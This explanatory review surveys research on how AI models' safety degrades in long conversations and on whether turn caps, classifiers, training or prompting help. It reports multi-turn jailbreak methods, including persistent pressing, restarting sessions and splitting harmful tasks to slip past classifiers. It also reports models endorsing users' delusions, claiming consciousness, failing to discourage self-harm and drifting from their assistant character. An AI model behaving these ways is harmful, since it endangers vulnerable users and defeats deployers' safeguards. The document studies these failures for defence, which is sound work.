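In each conversation, one copy of a model acted as the assistant and a second copy played a user with a fixed harmful goal. The goal was to get either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional, such as dosing, or dangerous information about building weapons. The simulated user kept pressing its request but did not use disguised text, personas or other known jailbreak methods. Llama Guard 4, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

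Salmani and Lewis measure length as "depth", which counts messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they built ten complete trees for each model and request. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on, until each tree contained 2,048 conversations. Because the number of branches doubles with every message, they ran the long conversations without branching, 2,500 for each model and request.

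This table gives the safe-response rate at three points. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply | Share of fall by sixth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | 73% |
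| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | 75% |

### What a turn cap would have prevented

A cap of five or six turns, like the first two caps on Bing, would have come too late to prevent most of this decline, because safety began to fall at around the second reply and fell more slowly later on. To avoid the decline, a deployer would have to end sessions after one or two turns, which would rule out most ordinary follow-up questions.

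The cap looks even weaker against someone who needs only one harmful answer. The sixth reply was unsafe in 39–62% of conversations, depending on the model and request, so a six-turn cap would have come too late to prevent an unsafe reply in at least that share of them.

The falling rates also don't prove that per-turn risk, which covers only the first failure, rises with length, because Salmani and Lewis continued each conversation after its first unsafe reply. Suppose a model has a constant 10% chance of producing its first unsafe reply at each turn, and every reply after that is also unsafe. Its safe-response rate would fall from 90% at the first reply to 53% at the sixth, much like the rates in the table. By the fifty-first reply it would be below 1%, so the real models must sometimes have returned to safe replies or become less likely to fail for the first time.

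A cap on interaction length cannot reduce a risk that stays constant as a conversation continues. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests measure the time to the first unsafe reply and how often models recover after partly complying. These measurements would help show whether a cap reduces the risk or only ends conversations that have already gone wrong.

### Whether the history weakened the models

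The best evidence that conversation history affects the safety of replies comes from the simulated user's messages, which Llama Guard also labelled. Many were unsafe at first, but they generally became milder. After about 15 to 20 turns, around half or more were safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the assistant's replies continued to get less safe. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer as the messages became milder.

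The model may have been continuing the pattern of its earlier concessions and unsafe replies. But Salmani and Lewis warn that a harmless-looking message can still pursue the harmful goal, for instance by asking a follow-up question about an earlier unsafe answer. They also note that the increasingly adversarial context may have affected how the classifier scored the replies.

The experiment could not show whether length alone caused the decline, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own replies all grew together.

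These numbers should not be generalised too far for other reasons as well. The models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the experiment covered only two requests, with no human users. Llama Guard was the only classifier used, and this matters most for the medical request. Some medical questions deserve an answer, and another judge might have accepted replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. All three models had lower safe-response rates on the medical request than on the weapons request at both the sixth and the fifty-first reply.

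### A large fall within three turns

Safety can fall even faster when the user escalates gradually. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn Japanese conversations designed to lead them into violating medical ethics. The conversations drew on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third.

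Three-quarters of that fall came with the first follow-up, so even a three-turn cap would not have prevented that part. These conversations were designed to start with a mild question and become more harmful, so part of the fall reflects harder questions. Salmani and Lewis's user, by contrast, pursued the same harmful goal from the beginning. Liu and colleagues did not test longer conversations, so the scores might have levelled off or continued to fall.

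Scores varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 at every turn, and GPT-5 stayed between 8.0 and 9.0, but several models specialised for medicine scored below 4.0 by the third turn. The specialisation itself seems to have lowered their scores, since the general model Qwen3-32B averaged 6.40 and a version with extra medical training averaged 4.85. A hospital using the specialised version would have more to gain from changing the model than from limiting conversations to three turns.

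### Starting again in a new session

A turn cap applies to a single session, and a determined user can open another. Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to repeated single-turn attempts. If so, a turn cap gives little protection, because the user can make the same number of attempts in new sessions.

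Fresh attempts can succeed because models don't always make the same decision about the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and levels of randomness. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the decision to refuse, partly comply or fully comply changed at least once. At the highest level of randomness, the decision changed for 13–24% of requests in only five attempts.

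Some changes were only between refusing and giving limited information with warnings, so not every change produced a harmful answer. The instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases. By Larsen's measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Restarting probably helps users most with requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may be more consistent.

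Restarting also probably works less well than continuing for some kinds of attack. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of whether people could make AI agents authorise improper payments, extra turns made one kind of attempt about a hundred times more successful but barely helped most others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against combining success rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and multi-turn attacks unless the tests used the same attacks, judges and sampling rules.

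### Limits per session, per day and per account

Even if a reset fully restores a model's first-turn safety, a per-session cap does little to stop someone who keeps restarting. Llama's result on the weapons request was the best in the table at the sixth reply, yet at least 39% of its conversations had produced an unsafe reply by then. Bing's limits from 21 February 2023 would have allowed ten such conversations a day. If the ten outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be more than 99%.

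A daily limit reduces the number of attempts, but a general assistant's limit has to be high enough for ordinary work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a user who makes 50 attempts a day has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. Keeping that chance below 5% would mean allowing the user only five attempts in total.

No general assistant could limit users to five turns for the lifetime of an account, but a deployer could count only suspicious requests and restrict accounts that keep making them. The deployer would need a record of what users tried to do, even when the model refused. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content across a whole conversation. With the intent label, a security team could find someone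 who made the same kind of harmful request in twenty sessions and was refused each time.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, and it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly. A user can still get around an account limit by opening another account, but that usually takes more effort than starting a new chat.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can end a chat of any length as a last resort, when a user persists with harmful or abusive requests after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly in case its models have welfare that matters morally. It has the same weakness against misuse as a turn cap, because the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there, but it interrupts far fewer people.

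Caps on interaction length and counts of suspicious requests can both affect innocent users. A nurse who asks about lethal doses may be refused at first, then get a useful answer after explaining why she needs the information. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) sets out a test for this situation. It takes a harmless request that sounds harmful and compares the model's first reply, its replies after the user clarifies, and its reply when the user explains everything at the start. Before setting a cap, a deployer could use the same comparison to find out how many turns legitimate users need.

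### Training models to withstand persistence

Training can reduce the success of multi-turn attacks without limiting conversation length. *TRACE* does this using only single requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe reply. Ordinary methods score each reply as a whole, while *TRACE* gives extra weight to the tokens that lead into a refusal, even if the refusal becomes clear only later in the reply. At selected points in the unsafe reply, it also makes both the original token and its likely substitutes less probable.

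The researchers tested five models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, against seven kinds of multi-turn attack. On average, the attacks succeeded 52.81% of the time with previous training methods and 28.98% with the new one. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points, which is a small loss of usefulness. A 29% success rate is still a serious problem for dangerous requests.

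*TRACE* also gives a condition under which training on single requests should carry over to long conversations. Suppose training makes unsafe tokens 20 times less likely in response to a training request. In a long conversation with the same harmful aim, the probability of unsafe tokens might differ from that for the single request by up to a factor of two, both before and after training. In the worst case, training makes unsafe tokens in the conversation only $20/(2 \times 2) = 5$ times less likely. More generally, if training reduces the risk by a factor of $k$ and the mismatch is at most a factor of $m$, the risk in the conversation falls by a factor of at least $k/m^2$. This guarantee applies only if the training covers the same harmful aim.

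Other researchers have trained models directly on multi-turn conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found that those trained for safety on single exchanges lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests. Models trained on simulated multi-turn conversations remained strong in both settings. Multi-turn training also improved safety on single requests, so developers may not have to sacrifice single-turn safety to improve multi-turn safety.

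The leading companies' own tests suggest that newer models are better at resisting persistent users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger came from the broader context rather than an explicit request, and refused fewer harmless requests.

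The problem persists in the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says reviewers saw the model sometimes relax "a line it had already drawn" in extended conversations. In child-safety tests without standing instructions, it handled 99.9% of single harmful requests safely but only 84% of multi-turn conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single inappropriate reply counts against an entire conversation.

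Adding the standing instructions used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, raised the multi-turn score to 100%. Deployers can add instructions about as quickly as a turn cap, without cutting users' conversations short. However, Anthropic's result does not show whether the instructions would still work in very long contexts, where safety instructions have failed in other tests.

### Classifiers that judge the whole conversation

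A deployer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to block harmful replies. This works better when the classifier can take earlier messages into account. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested classifiers on harmful computer tasks split into innocent-looking steps. The best classifier flagged 4% of the tasks from the first step alone and 27% when it received all the steps. At that rate, these classifiers would be a poor defence by themselves.

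A turn cap could make it harder for a classifier to detect users who keep pressing a harmful request. Someone who spreads a harmful task across several short sessions gives the classifier less evidence in each one, unless the deployer combines evidence across sessions. The reset that clears harmful patterns from the model's context may therefore also help the user hide their goal.

Classifiers built for a specific danger can do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and attackers could get past it by making a reply look harmless by itself. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges the reply as the model writes it, in the context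 of the conversation.

They then paid people to look for serious weaknesses. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, but two is too few to rule out chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers think this made little difference.

The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that needs little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first check uses the model's internal activity, which is already available while it writes. This reduced the compute to less than a fortieth of what the new classifier used alone. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that reliably obtained detailed answers to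 all eight test questions.

The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, while Microsoft's first cap on Bing would have interrupted at least 10% of conversations. The units differ, and Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower range of harms than Microsoft was worried about. But for weapons requests, where a single detailed answer could do great damage, the classifier interrupts far fewer people than a five-turn cap and still works when the user starts a new session.

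## Conversations with users who hold delusional beliefs

A long conversation can also go wrong when the user has no harmful aim. Since 2025, psychiatrists and journalists have described people who developed delusions (false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence) while talking to a chatbot for weeks. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the beliefs often concern a spiritual revelation, a conscious AI or a romance with the chatbot. Some of these people had a history of psychosis or mood disorder, and others had no psychiatric history. It is still unclear how often a chatbot causes a delusion and how often it worsens one that was already developing.

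These conversations can run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges, so a turn cap seems a natural remedy. Through in-context learning, a model that has agreed with the user is likely to keep agreeing, but the same history shows that the user is unwell. A reset removes both the earlier agreement and the warning signs, so whether it helps depends on which influences the model more.

### One conversation at three lengths

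Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same earlier conversation at different lengths. In it, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and an early version of GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's replies. After 50 turns, Lee and the chatbot were treating his odd perceptions as possible glitches in the simulation. After 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

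The researchers then sent each model 12 test messages from Lee: with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. In one message he plans to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants help cutting off his family. Raters with psychology training scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on four protective ones, such as questioning the belief or suggesting outside help. These are some of the average scores:

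| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but with all 116 turns it took on the Anima character and claimed to be a mind created by their conversations, an extreme case of persona drift. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose similarly, from 0.90 to 2.08. It objected to some dangerous plans, but its arguments treated the delusion as true. For instance, it urged Lee to keep taking his medication so that he could go on cataloguing glitches. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a risk score of 1.65 with no history, and its scores did not change significantly.

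GPT-5.2 Instant improved over the first 50 turns, with its risk score falling from 0.33 to 0.04 and its safety score rising from 1.71 to 2.71. Both scores then levelled off. Without history, it often took Lee's messages as philosophy or metaphor, but with history it quoted his earlier remarks as signs that he was relying on it too much. Claude's gain also came in the first 50 turns. The later dip in its score was not statistically significant, but a few of its replies after 116 turns accepted Lee's "awakening" as real while discouraging him from acting on it.

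### What a reset would do

For GPT-4o, a reset would have cut the risk score by almost two-thirds, from 2.12 to 0.77. More than half of the rise in the score had happened by turn 50, so a 50-turn cap would have come late. GPT-4o was also unsafe without conversation history. When Lee wrote that his reflection was a hostile being, the model suggested that he contact a paranormal investigator.

Resetting the conversation would hardly help with Grok, which often endorsed delusions from the first message. With GPT-5.2 it would do harm, because the safety score would fall from 2.71 back to 1.71. A deployer who capped GPT-5.2 at 50 turns would end conversations just when the model was most likely to detect that something was wrong.

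After a reset, Lee would still hold his belief when he opened the next session. The interruption could itself be risky. Nicholls and colleagues warn that when a chatbot has helped to build a delusion and then abruptly rejects it, the user may feel abandoned but keep the belief. Claude and GPT-5.2 sometimes made the change less abrupt by admitting that earlier replies had been wrong and explaining why their answers had changed. A model can't do this after a reset, because it no longer has the earlier replies. Nobody has tested how people with delusions react to either approach.

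Every model in this experiment inherited a conversation that another model had written, and the two safest recovered with the whole history in place. This suggests that a reset may not be more useful when a deployer installs a safer model and users continue their old conversations.

### Real conversations from 18 people

Lee is fictional and his decline follows a plan, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from 18 real people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Allan Brooks, who had become delusional during a very long ChatGPT conversation, helped connect the researchers with participants. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o wrote almost 90% of those from chatbots.

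The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from these logs. In each one, the original chatbot clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. Newer models wrote a reply to each user message in the excerpt. The conversation before each message always came from the original log and never included the new model's earlier replies, so a good answer could not change the course of the conversation. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed the behaviour in question.

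To measure the effect of conversation history, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation added before each excerpt. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to the original excerpts and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages, or roughly 175 turns, were added.

A longer history also contains more bad replies for the model to copy. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of length with a regression:

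$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that show the same behaviour. The constant $\alpha$ sets the starting level, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_d$ is the effect of 100 more messages when $p$ stays the same.

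For GPT-5.4, 100 more messages increased delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as claiming a special bond with the user, by about six. They reduced discouragement of harm by about four points. Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and help with harmful acts did not clearly change.

These effects are not due to length alone. The regression accounts for earlier replies of the same kind, but a long history can also include a pet name for the chatbot, an invented shared past or months of affection, and GPT-5.4 may have been responding to those.

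### How much the choice of model matters

The differences between models on the original short excerpts were much larger than the effect of 100 extra messages. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. If its rate rose by four percentage points per 100 messages, GPT-5.4 would need about 870 more messages to reach GPT-4o's rate, over twice as many as the researchers added. For relationship behaviour, the rates were 36.0% and 11.1%, and GPT-5.4 would need about 415 more messages. Both estimates assume that the rates keep rising linearly and that the share of bad earlier replies does not change.

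The comparison is simplest for self-harm. GPT-4o failed to discourage it in 70.0% of replies to the short excerpts, while GPT-5.4 failed in 41.1% even with 350 more messages of history. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 would therefore have helped these users more than repeatedly resetting GPT-4o to a short history.

The next table covers three of the behaviours and gives the share of replies that showed each one. Each column is based on a different set of excerpts, because the researchers scored each behaviour only on excerpts they had chosen for it.

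| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Replies in the original logs | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, endorsed few delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a model can rarely behave badly and still be unsafe. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed a delusion outright. Most of its 15.6% rate in the delusional category came from mystical or metaphysical talk, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. A four-point rise in this category could therefore mean more mystical or metaphysical talk, with little change in outright endorsement.

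The real rates may be higher. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the original replies in this category (a figure that includes some replies from other models), against 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. Some of the gap was inevitable because the researchers chose excerpts with bad original replies. But ChatGPT may also have drawn on memories of other conversations, and Moore and colleagues did not test any memory system.

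### Why history helped GPT-5.2 and hurt GPT-5.4

GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation history grew, while GPT-5.4, released three months later, became less safe. OpenAI may have made the later model worse in this respect, but neither study ran both models on the same material, so differences between the experiments could also explain the opposite results.

One difference between the two studies is the starting point. GPT-5.2's whole gain came between no history and 50 turns, whereas Moore and colleagues started with excerpts that already contained up to 20 messages and clear signs of trouble, then added hundreds more. Perhaps a well-trained model needs only a little history to recognise that a user is delusional, and further history mostly adds bad examples. Safety would then rise early and slowly decline, which would fit both studies. This seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence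 for it is weak. The first reply in each of Moore and colleagues' excerpts also had almost no history before it, and Claude's dip after 50 turns in the other experiment could be chance.

The added history also differed in content. Lee gets steadily worse, so the danger becomes clearer as his conversation goes on. Real users are less consistent. One excerpt in the logs is about a workout, lunch and a family cruise. Messages like these may strengthen the user's relationship with the chatbot without giving the model any reason for concern.

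The studies also treated warmth differently. Nicholls and colleagues found that Claude's expressions of care became more intense between 50 and 116 turns, rising from 2.17 to 2.80 on a scale of 0 to 3. They recorded this separately from risk because a caring reply can also be safe. Moore and colleagues counted expressions of friendship and romantic interest towards the user as behaviours linked to delusions, so the same change in tone could count against a model in their study but not in the other.

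Nicholls and colleagues collected one reply to each test message at each length, so every comparison between lengths uses only 12 pairs of replies. Moore and colleagues had far more replies, but the excerpts about discouraging self-harm came from only six people. The tests with the longest history also excluded conversations that were too short, so some of the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% could come from differences in which users were included.

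The human raters agreed well with one another (intraclass correlation 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They didn't know which model had written each reply, but they knew how much history the model had received, which could have influenced their scores. In earlier tests on the same 16 behaviours, GPT-5.1's judgements matched human labels 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.509 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement is good enough to detect large differences between models, but it gives less confidence in a change of four points.

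GPT-5.1 also read the longer history when it judged the replies, and classifiers can become less sensitive as text gets longer. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on unsafe passages surrounded by harmless text. The classifiers caught 76% of the passages in texts of about 250 tokens but only 25% in texts of 32,000 tokens. If GPT-5.1 had a similar weakness, it would have missed some delusional replies in the longest histories, and the true rise in such replies would be larger than measured. But it would also have missed some replies that discouraged self-harm, which would make the model's decline in discouraging it look larger than it was. The problem was probably milder than in *LongGuard* because GPT-5.1 had to judge only the last message.

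### When models intervene

A model's average behavior over a conversation can hide large differences in timing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often at turn four and less and less after that, while GPT-5 started low and peaked near the end. A five-turn cap would have ended the conversation just after GPT-4o's peak and long before GPT-5's.

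*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) compared simulated users who were distressed and delusional with matched users who were only distressed. Over 16 turns, the users' distress grew until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Claude Haiku 4.5 directed 67% of the delusional users to outside help at the first sign of mild distress, and almost all of them by turn eight. OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, suggested outside help in only 8.3% of its replies to delusional users during the last four turns, compared with 37.2% of its replies to users who were only distressed.

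When the researchers asked the models to rate users' distress, the models recognised it about as often in delusional users as in the others, so a failure to notice distress does not explain OLMo's problem. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer interventions when the user was delusional, but not when the user was only distressed. The researchers suggest that each accepted premise makes it harder for the model to object later. A reset would clear these premises, but the user could start the process again by restating the belief in the next session.

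Whether distress built up early or late in the 16 turns made little difference, and the choice of model mattered far more. Fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion, compared with 41–61% for the four open-weight models. Although both had low rates, Claude was more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5.

All of these results depend on the product and the date. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, which Nicholls and colleagues used for their tests. The difference for GPT-5 was smaller and in the opposite direction. In August 2025, GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as many bad behaviours as good ones. By October that ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The two human graders in this study agreed only moderately, but grading error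 is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size. A turn cap that a deployer sets after one round of tests could be wrong two months later.

### Prompting the model during the conversation

A deployer can also leave the conversation open and change the model's instructions when a user seems delusional. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users who imitated people from Reddit forums about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. At each turn, a small classifier scored the user's latest message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language, and the researchers gave the score to the chatbot. In conversations with GPT-5, the average score rose by 0.021 per turn over 34 turns when the model did not receive the scores and fell by 0.019 per turn when it did. The researchers found the same reversal with versions of Llama and Qwen.

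This required no retraining and no limit on length, but the measure is weak. The classifier learned to distinguish posts on those forums from posts on forums about subjects like cooking and engineering, so it may partly detect the topic. The simulated users were also language models, which could have followed the chatbot's change of tone more readily than a person with a firm delusion would.

Aquilina and colleagues tested several kinds of prompting on the four open-weight models. Asking the models to assess the user's distress before replying made them less likely to enable harm, but most of this benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. Confirmation of delusions fell significantly only when the models first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote themselves advice on how to reply. Even then, they intervened less often with delusional users than with users who were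 only distressed.

Asking the model to summarize the conversation before each reply cut the odds that it would suggest outside help by about 40%. The researchers think the summary led the model to rehearse the delusion. This is a reason to check how a summary describes a user's beliefs before relying on it to make long conversations safer, although the experiment did not test compaction.

Prompting of this kind depends on detecting delusions, which the open-weight models often did badly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. A separate classifier that reads the whole conversation might do better, but it would be subject to the loss of sensitivity that *LongGuard* found. When unsafe material recurred throughout the text, the loss was smaller, and classifiers still caught about two-thirds of the material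 at 32,000 tokens. Delusional conversations may be closer to that case, since the same beliefs keep coming up.

False alarms are unavoidable when a detector screens millions of users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 700 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all 700 and wrongly flagged just 1% of everyone else would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million users. Most of the people wrongly flagged would lose very little if a flag only made the next reply more cautious, but they would all lose their conversation if it ended the session. A turn cap on everyone could interrupt many more people.

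## Drift away from the assistant's normal character

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation, as GPT-4o did when it took on the Anima character. Drift is hard to judge from replies alone, because a warm or playful reply may be safe. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside the model and found that it depended heavily on the topic, whereas a turn cap applies regardless of topic.

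### Finding the assistant's position inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that separates the assistant from other characters. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

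They started with 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also gave 1,200 replies as its normal self. Another model checked how fully each reply adopted its role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't adopt it enough. They then averaged the activations for each role and for the normal assistant, and subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the assistant:

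$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

The direction $v$ is called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on it is how far the reply's average activations lie in that direction. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the assistant's end, and the ghost and hermit roles are near the other.

Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations towards the assistant's end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character. Qwen had been playing a debugger while still calling itself a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations the other way, it said it was a software developer named Alex Carter.

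### Which conversations drifted

Lu and colleagues then followed the models' positions through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The four domains were coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, making 100 conversations per domain. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user.

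In coding and writing conversations, the models generally stayed in the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three drifted away from it, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most when the subject was AI's inner life.

The simulated users may have made drift more likely than in ordinary use, because their instructions described their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior". But they had the same instructions in all four domains, so this doesn't easily explain the difference between topics. The averages for later turns are less certain because some conversations ended early. The researchers included every turn that at least ten conversations had reached.

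### The latest message and the length of the conversation

To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position (measured by $R^2$), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

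The second figure could be low even if the latest message completely determined the model's position. If successive positions had a correlation of 0.8 because people usually stay on one subject, the latest message would explain only $(1 - 0.8)/2 = 10\%$ of the variation in movement, because movement also depends on the message before it.

Requests for technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models close to their normal assistant character. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away from it. If the latest message matters this much, resetting the conversation will do little for a user who returns to the same subject. The history may still matter indirectly, since someone who has discussed their distress for ten turns will probably write a different next message from someone who has just started.

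In one test, changing the subject had part of the effect of a reset. The researchers used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a broker of illegal stock tips, then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range, even though the whole role-play was still in its context. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful requests, but after the ordinary questions it refused the next one in half of the trials.

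### Whether drift leads to harm

Lu and colleagues tested the link between position and harm in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model a role and asked a harmless question. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. The model's position after the first turn correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second.

A correlation of that size means position accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in the harmful-reply rate. The role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful, so distance from the assistant is better understood as a sign of risk than as harm in itself.

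The researchers assigned the roles directly in this experiment, so it can't show how much harm gradual drift causes. They offer only a few case studies of gradual drift. In one, Llama became more romantic as its position fell, and eventually encouraged a simulated user who hinted at suicide. These cases show that drift can accompany serious harm, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What a uniform turn cap would do

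By this measure, a turn cap restricts the wrong conversations. Bing's first cap of five turns would have split a 15-turn coding session into three and prevented very little drift. Its June 2023 cap of 30 would not have interrupted any of these conversations, even those that drifted furthest.

In some conversations, the model may leave its normal character too early for any length cap to help. Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement with a similar direction, the one along which the roles varied most, and found that therapy-like and philosophical conversations sometimes started far from the assistant's end instead of moving there gradually. Models can also drift quickly from characters that developers assign. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

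A deployer could instead cap the length of conversations only on topics that cause drift. That would spare programmers, but it would cut off people confiding in the chatbot about their distress, for whom a sudden ending might be especially hard. It might be better to monitor the model's position on the axis and intervene only when it falls, which Lu and colleagues suggest.

### Real coding sessions

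Coding sessions may be less stable than the 15-turn simulations suggest. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, mostly for software engineering, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. They copied the context at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant manner. They then compared this score with the score after meaningless text of the same length.

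Of 23 models tested on one session of 1,242 turns, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the meaningless text. For example, a model that normally said it had no preferences might instead answer "Python".

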